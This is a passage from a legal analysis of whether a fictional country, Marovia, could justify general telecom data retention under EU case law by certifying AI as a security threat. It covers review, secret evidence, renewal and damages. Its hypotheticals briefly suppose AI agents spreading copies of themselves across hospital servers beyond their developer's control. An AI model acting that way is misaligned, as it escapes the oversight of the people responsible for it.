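Suppose instead that engineers at two Marovian hospitals had found the same agents on their servers, that the traffic came from rented machines in several countries, and that the developer could not say how many copies existed. The threat would then be present, and the judge should accept the certification of it. The retention order must still fit that threat, so the judge might approve only part of it, allowing the retention of connection records at compute providers but refusing the retention of telephone records until there was some sign that people were helping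 the agents.

### A draft that adds AI to terrorism

- Threat: terrorist attacks and cyberattacks on essential services, which AI makes easier to prepare.
- Evidence: two terrorist attacks since 2024, in which three people died; four foiled terrorist plots; and a foiled intrusion into a power company, in which the attackers used an AI model to write some of their code.
- Link to Marovia: all seven events took place there.
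- Data: traffic and location data of all users.

This order would probably survive, because it resembles the orders that French judges have upheld and its evidence consists mostly of recent events in the country itself. The judge may ask what the sentences about AI contribute, since the minister would still have six terrorist events and an attempted attack on the power supply without them. If the terrorism were removed, the remaining evidence would be one foiled intrusion by people who used AI for part of the work.

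The judge should therefore say which threat justifies the order. If the judge finds only that the threats are sufficient "taken together", a later minister could claim that a court had accepted AI as a threat to national security. Renewal would also be harder to assess, because if the terrorist group disbanded in 2027, nobody would know whether the rest of the certification had ever been enough to justify the order. An honest official would describe AI as one of the attackers' methods, and certify it as a separate threat only with separate evidence.

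### The drafts beside the French file

The table compares the drafts with the French Conseil d'État's 2023 account of the threat and counts the Hugging Face intrusion as one event.

| | French file, 2023 | Weapons uplift | Loss of control | AI added to terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 8 terrorist attacks | 1 espionage campaign | 4 intrusions | 2 terrorist attacks |
| Foiled attacks | 10 terrorist plots, plus an unstated number of cyberattacks | 0 | 0 | 4 terrorist plots and 1 cyberattack |
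| Attacks known to have targeted the certifying state | All | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Attacks known to have involved AI | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The table leaves out the man with the laptop because the police found no plan. The Court of Justice has set no minimum number of events, and one well-documented attack on a Marovian hospital would count for more than the four intrusions abroad. Still, it matters that the two drafts that rely on AI alone contain no attack on Marovia, while the draft with seven attacks relies on AI for only one of them.

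### A review that can stop the order

La Quadrature du Net requires review by a court or an independent body whose decision binds the government. The minister might prefer to submit the certification to a committee of AI experts, who would probably understand the evidence better than a judge. Their advice could be valuable, but it would not meet this requirement because the minister would be free to ignore it.

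The reviewer must also verify that the threat exists, not just that the right official signed the certification or that a reasonable minister could have believed in the threat. If the minister claims that a model can guide an amateur through making a toxin, the reviewer must decide whether the evidence supports that claim. A reviewer who cannot follow the evidence should appoint an expert with no ties to the government or the developer.

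The Court did not specify whether review must come before the order takes effect. The French challengers waited more than eight months for a decision, while the Irish judge decides in advance but hears only the minister's side. Marovia could avoid both problems by having a judge decide before retention begins and appointing a lawyer to argue against the order. In an emergency, the minister could start retention at once and bring the case to the judge within days. The judge should then assess only the evidence the minister had when signing the order, so that the government cannot order retention first and look for reasons later.

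### Secret grounds and secret evidence

Some of the evidence for an AI certification would be secret, and the people challenging the order would want to see it. The leading judgment on this problem is *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived lawfully in the United Kingdom for fifteen years with his British wife. In 2005, after he travelled to Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he came back the next year, the authorities refused him entry on grounds of public security.

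A special tribunal heard his appeal partly in closed session. Two special advocates, lawyers who may see secret evidence, represented him there, but after reading the evidence they needed the tribunal's permission to discuss it with him. The tribunal found that he had taken part in terrorist activities in the 1990s. In its public judgment, it admitted that he had learned "little of the case against" him.

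The Court of Justice has held that a state refusing to disclose its grounds or evidence must prove that disclosure would really harm its security. The national court may not presume this harm, and it must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. If it finds that disclosure would not harm security and the authorities still refuse, it must judge the decision under review only on the grounds and evidence they have disclosed.

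The state may keep evidence secret if disclosing it would be harmful, for example by endangering an informant's life or revealing a method of investigation. It must still tell the person the essence of the grounds. In an invented example, "you supplied this network with weapons in 1995" is a ground, and the informant's report is the evidence for it. The court must also consider whether the secrecy makes the evidence less convincing, since nobody has had a proper chance to contradict it.

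The Court applied these principles again on 16 July 2026 in Bukla (a fictitious name), a case about a foreign footballer. He came to Hungary in 2005 and lives there with his Hungarian partner and their two children. A security agency, the Constitutional Protection Office, called him a threat to national security in an opinion that gave no reasons. The immigration authority had to follow this opinion without seeing the information behind it. It ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years.

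According to the CJEU's *EU citizenship* (2026), a press release on the judgment, a state may not require an authority to act on an unexplained opinion without examining the person's circumstances and whether the decision is proportionate. The footballer was also entitled to know the essence of the grounds and to use it in his defence. A public prosecutor could read the secret file but could not tell him anything about it, and the Court held that this did not adequately protect his rights. The reviewing court need not have the power to declassify documents, but it must be able to draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose, and it must judge the decision solely on the grounds and evidence it has received.

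In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) describes what happened in Hungary after an earlier judgment, in 2022, required the same disclosure in asylum cases. In several cases, the security agencies issued new opinions that the person was no longer a risk instead of revealing why they had previously seen a risk. In others, they disclosed a single sentence referring to a criminal offence. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has campaigned and litigated against these practices, so this is one side's account. The agencies may have dropped some cases to protect a valuable source, not because the evidence was poor. But the duty of disclosure clearly made them reconsider, and it also tempted them to disclose as little as possible. A minister who had issued an AI certification could likewise withdraw it or disclose very little.

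### From one footballer to eight million users

A retention order is not based on an accusation against anyone, which is the main obstacle to applying ZZ and Bukla to it. In ZZ the Court interpreted a directive that requires the authorities to inform the person concerned. Marovia's minister cannot give eight million people a hearing before signing an order. The French Conseil d'État has also held that a general measure need not include the facts it is based on.

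National judges have not always extended ZZ, even for decisions about individuals. The Court of Appeal's *Kiani v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015) describes an employment case in which the claimant argued that EU law entitled him to at least the gist of the secret case against him. A judge dismissed his first appeal.

There are good reasons to extend the principle anyway. The Court based it on Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy when a state violates someone's rights under EU law, and explained that people need to know the reasons for a decision to judge whether challenging it is worthwhile. Telephone users need to know those reasons as much as migrants do. Judging the Charter quotes the lawyer Samantha Knights, who finds the judgment "expressed in broad terms" and thinks it should apply widely. Van Harten likewise argues that the judgment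 matters in other fields of EU law where authorities use secret information.

The CJEU has since examined secret evidence under Article 47 outside immigration law, in *Protectus s.r.o. v Výbor Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (2024). That case still concerned a decision about one company, which had lost its security clearance.

The principle probably applies to a general order in a weaker form. Nobody could claim a personal explanation, but the state should publish the essence of the grounds with the order, so that a telecom company or a customer can decide whether to sue. For the stronger version of the weapons draft, the minister might write that an AI model has given effective help with a biological weapon, that a group in Marovia has obtained some of the equipment, and that some of its members are unidentified. The minister would not name the model, the supplier or the group.

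The judge must see the full file, however courts treat ZZ. This follows from La Quadrature du Net, because a judge cannot verify a threat from the minister's public summary.

### When the evidence is a developer's confidential test

Suppose a developer gives the minister a report on how well its model helps with making nerve agents, on condition that the report stays secret, and the minister relies on it. In ZZ, the reasons for secrecy concerned the security of the state, but a developer may also want to hide commercial plans or an embarrassing result. If the report contains instructions for making the agent, the minister has a strong reason to withhold them. If it contains only success rates and a comparison with a competitor's model, the judge should ask whether secrecy protects the security of the state or the developer's own interests.

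A minister who simply adopts the developer's conclusion is in much the same position as the Hungarian immigration authority, except that the developer's rating does not legally bind the minister. But if nobody in the ministry has seen the test or could understand it, the developer has in practice decided that the country faces a threat.

To check such a report, the judge would need at least the following:

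- the exact version of the model, and whether anyone can still use it
- the tasks, with the number of attempts and failures
- the safeguards that the developer had switched off
- the results of people who attempted the same tasks without the model
- the result of any attempt by a public laboratory to repeat the test

The number of attempts alone can change what a result means. A model that completed a dangerous task 12 times succeeded 80 per cent of the time if it made 15 attempts, but only 2 per cent of the time if it made 600.

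The developer may be in California and refuse to hand over these details. Under the approach in Bukla, the judge would then have to decide on the material the minister can produce, and a two-page summary would be weak support for recording everyone's communications. A government that is telling the truth could lose on this basis, which may seem unfair, but it can have its own experts test the model if they have access to it, whereas the public cannot test a secret summary.

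### A risk with no natural end

The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a state may renew a retention order because a threat continues, but added that such retention "cannot be systematic in nature". Taken literally, those words would forbid what the Court had just allowed, because retaining data on every user's communications is systematic. The Court more plausibly meant that general retention must not become a country's normal practice.

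AI makes that rule hard to follow. A terrorist group can lose its leaders, its money or its war, but AI models will probably keep becoming more capable. The claim that AI systems can help extremists make weapons may therefore be truer in 2030 than in 2026. Even though each order based on that claim would have an end date, the renewals could continue indefinitely.

The minister could reply that the order keeps being renewed because the threat persists, and that the public needs protection for as long as it does. That is a serious argument, but once a danger has become as permanent as serious crime, the state needs permanent measures that intrude less, such as safeguards on models and checks by laboratory suppliers.

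### What the border-control ruling adds

The Court took a much stricter view of renewal in *NW v Landespolizeidirektion Steiermark* (2022), a case about border controls inside the Schengen area, where people can normally cross borders without showing a passport. *Backtracking or defending free movement within the Schengen Area* (2023), a note in the Common Market Law Review, recounts that Austria reintroduced controls at its border with Slovenia in 2015 and re-enacted them every six months. Austria's reasons changed from migration to terrorism and organised crime, and then to the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2019 an Austrian scholar of EU law refused to show his passport at that border, was fined 36 euros and challenged the fine.

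The Schengen Borders Code then limited internal border controls to six months in total for a foreseeable threat. The Court held that this limit was mandatory and that a state could restart the controls only if it faced a new threat. eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Reintroduction of Internal Border Checks for Longer than Six Months* explains that the new threat had to be distinct from the original one, and that Austria had not shown one. The EU lengthened the limits when it amended the code in 2024.

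Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe had proposed a more flexible rule. He thought it absurd to make a state lift border controls while it still needed them, and he cited the passage on renewal in La Quadrature du Net. Under his proposal, a state could renew controls against a persistent threat, but the conditions would become stricter each time. According to Agence Europe's *Advocate General says Member States may periodically renew controls within the Schengen area*, the state would have to explain, with objective and detailed analyses, why the controls were still necessary and why police checks, intelligence or cooperation with other states would not be enough.

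An opponent of the Marovian order could not rely on NW alone to argue that renewal requires a new threat. In NW, the Court applied a time limit set by legislation, but its data retention judgments set no maximum period and accept that the same threat may justify renewal. NW is more useful against a minister who claims that courts cannot review the length of the order because the government is responsible for security. Germany made a similar argument about the border controls in NW, and the Court rejected it.

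In any case, a rule requiring a new threat would do little to restrain an AI order. Carlier and Frasca, legal scholars at the Université catholique de Louvain, predicted that states would easily find or even fabricate new threats, noting that Austria added the war in Ukraine to its reasons for border controls in November 2022. In a later border case, the French Conseil d'État accepted that a threat is new if new events change its "actuality, scope or consistency". Developers release new models every few months, so under that definition a government could certify a new AI threat whenever it liked.

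The rule that the Court rejected for borders would therefore suit AI better. Carlier and Frasca also prefer it and stress that the state would have to evaluate how effective the original measure had been. To do this, Marovia would have to report what investigators had found in the records and explain why a narrower order would now fail. It could not meet either requirement by pointing to the release of a more capable model.

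### Facts that would end or renew the order

The minister should state in the order the conditions that would end it, before anyone has an interest in whether they have been met. Somebody outside the ministry should be able to observe whether each condition is met. "AI no longer threatens Marovia" is useless as a condition because nobody could say when it was true. The conditions below are proposed for the stronger versions of the drafts on weapons uplift and loss of control.

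| Subject | Facts that should end the order | Facts that could support renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The group with an AI-assisted weapon | Police have identified the members and seized the equipment | An unidentified member has bought more equipment, or another group has begun similar work |
| The model it uses | Tests by a public laboratory show that its help does not work in practice | The laboratory confirms the help, and a group with some means still has access |
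| AI agents on hospital servers | Providers have stopped every known copy, and no Marovian network has detected the agents for 90 days | The agents have appeared on another Marovian network since the last order |
| Use of the records | Investigators have not needed them for six months and cannot say how they would | The records have helped to find an accomplice or a machine that other methods had missed |

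The periods of 90 days and six months are arbitrary, and a judge might choose others. But with a fixed period, everybody can see when it has passed. The conditions should not be completely automatic, because a careful group may stay quiet for months and agents may hide. If the minister believes this is happening, the minister should have to convince the judge with evidence, and silence alone should not count as evidence.

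A request for renewal should include at least one important fact that is more recent than the previous order, even if the threat is old. The order should also specify what happens to stored records when it ends. If police arrest the whole group in March, providers should delete any records that aren't needed for an investigation or pending case, rather than keep them for the full twelve months.

### How such an order goes wrong

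A reviewer can easily tell whether an order rests on a forecast by crossing out every sentence about what AI may do in future and reading what remains. In the original draft on loss of control, some serious incidents remain, but none threatened Marovia. The reviewer can also change the country's name to Finland or Malta, and the certification should then no longer be convincing.

When an order based on AI risk also relies on a terrorist threat, the judge should disregard the terrorist threat and ask whether the AI evidence alone would support the order. If it would not, the order may still be lawful as a counter-terrorism measure, but the government should have to defend it as one.

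A judge can look for signs of automatic renewal by comparing the old and new certifications and checking the most recent event in each. If the text is the same and the latest event predates the first order, nobody has shown that the threat persists. Another sign is a renewal request that does not mention how often investigators used the records.

The certification may not show that the records are being used to investigate ordinary crime, so the judge needs the log of requests. Suppose the authorities consulted the records 1,000 times in a year, and 940 of those requests came from detectives working on thefts, drugs and fraud. The minister may have certified the threat sincerely, but the state is using the order mainly for everyday policing. The authorities should therefore state in each request which threat it concerns, and the provider should refuse any request that does not include this.

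### The price of an unlawful order

Estonia's general data retention law has led to the largest court award so far. In November 2026, Tallinn Administrative Court awarded each of the two claimants €150,000, plus legal costs of €25,000 and €8,302.40, for a total of about €333,000. The award was not final when ERR News reported it, because the state could appeal to Tallinn Circuit Court until 14 December.

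Estonian law allows such compensation only to people who have suffered particular harm, so the award does not mean that each of Marovia's eight million people could claim €150,000. The claimants, the businessman Parvel Pruunsild and the politician Priit Humal, met this condition because the authorities had used the data against them in a corruption case about the sale of a former museum building, and both men had been acquitted. The court held that this distinguished them from ordinary users and from people with convictions.

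The court set the amount well above the usual level, partly because of how the state had behaved. The Estonian law had conflicted with EU law since 2016, and the authorities should have understood this by June 2021, when the country's Supreme Court ruled on it. For more than three years after that, neither the government nor parliament resolved the conflict, and investigators kept requesting the data.

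A Marovian minister who made an honest mistake about an AI threat, and stopped retention as soon as a judge annulled the order, would be much less at fault. Large claims would become more likely if the ministry let retention continue or if prosecutors used the records in ordinary criminal cases. The Estonian court said the state should have told telecom companies that they no longer had to comply. Marovia could prepare such a notice with the order and send it on the day a judge rules against the certification.
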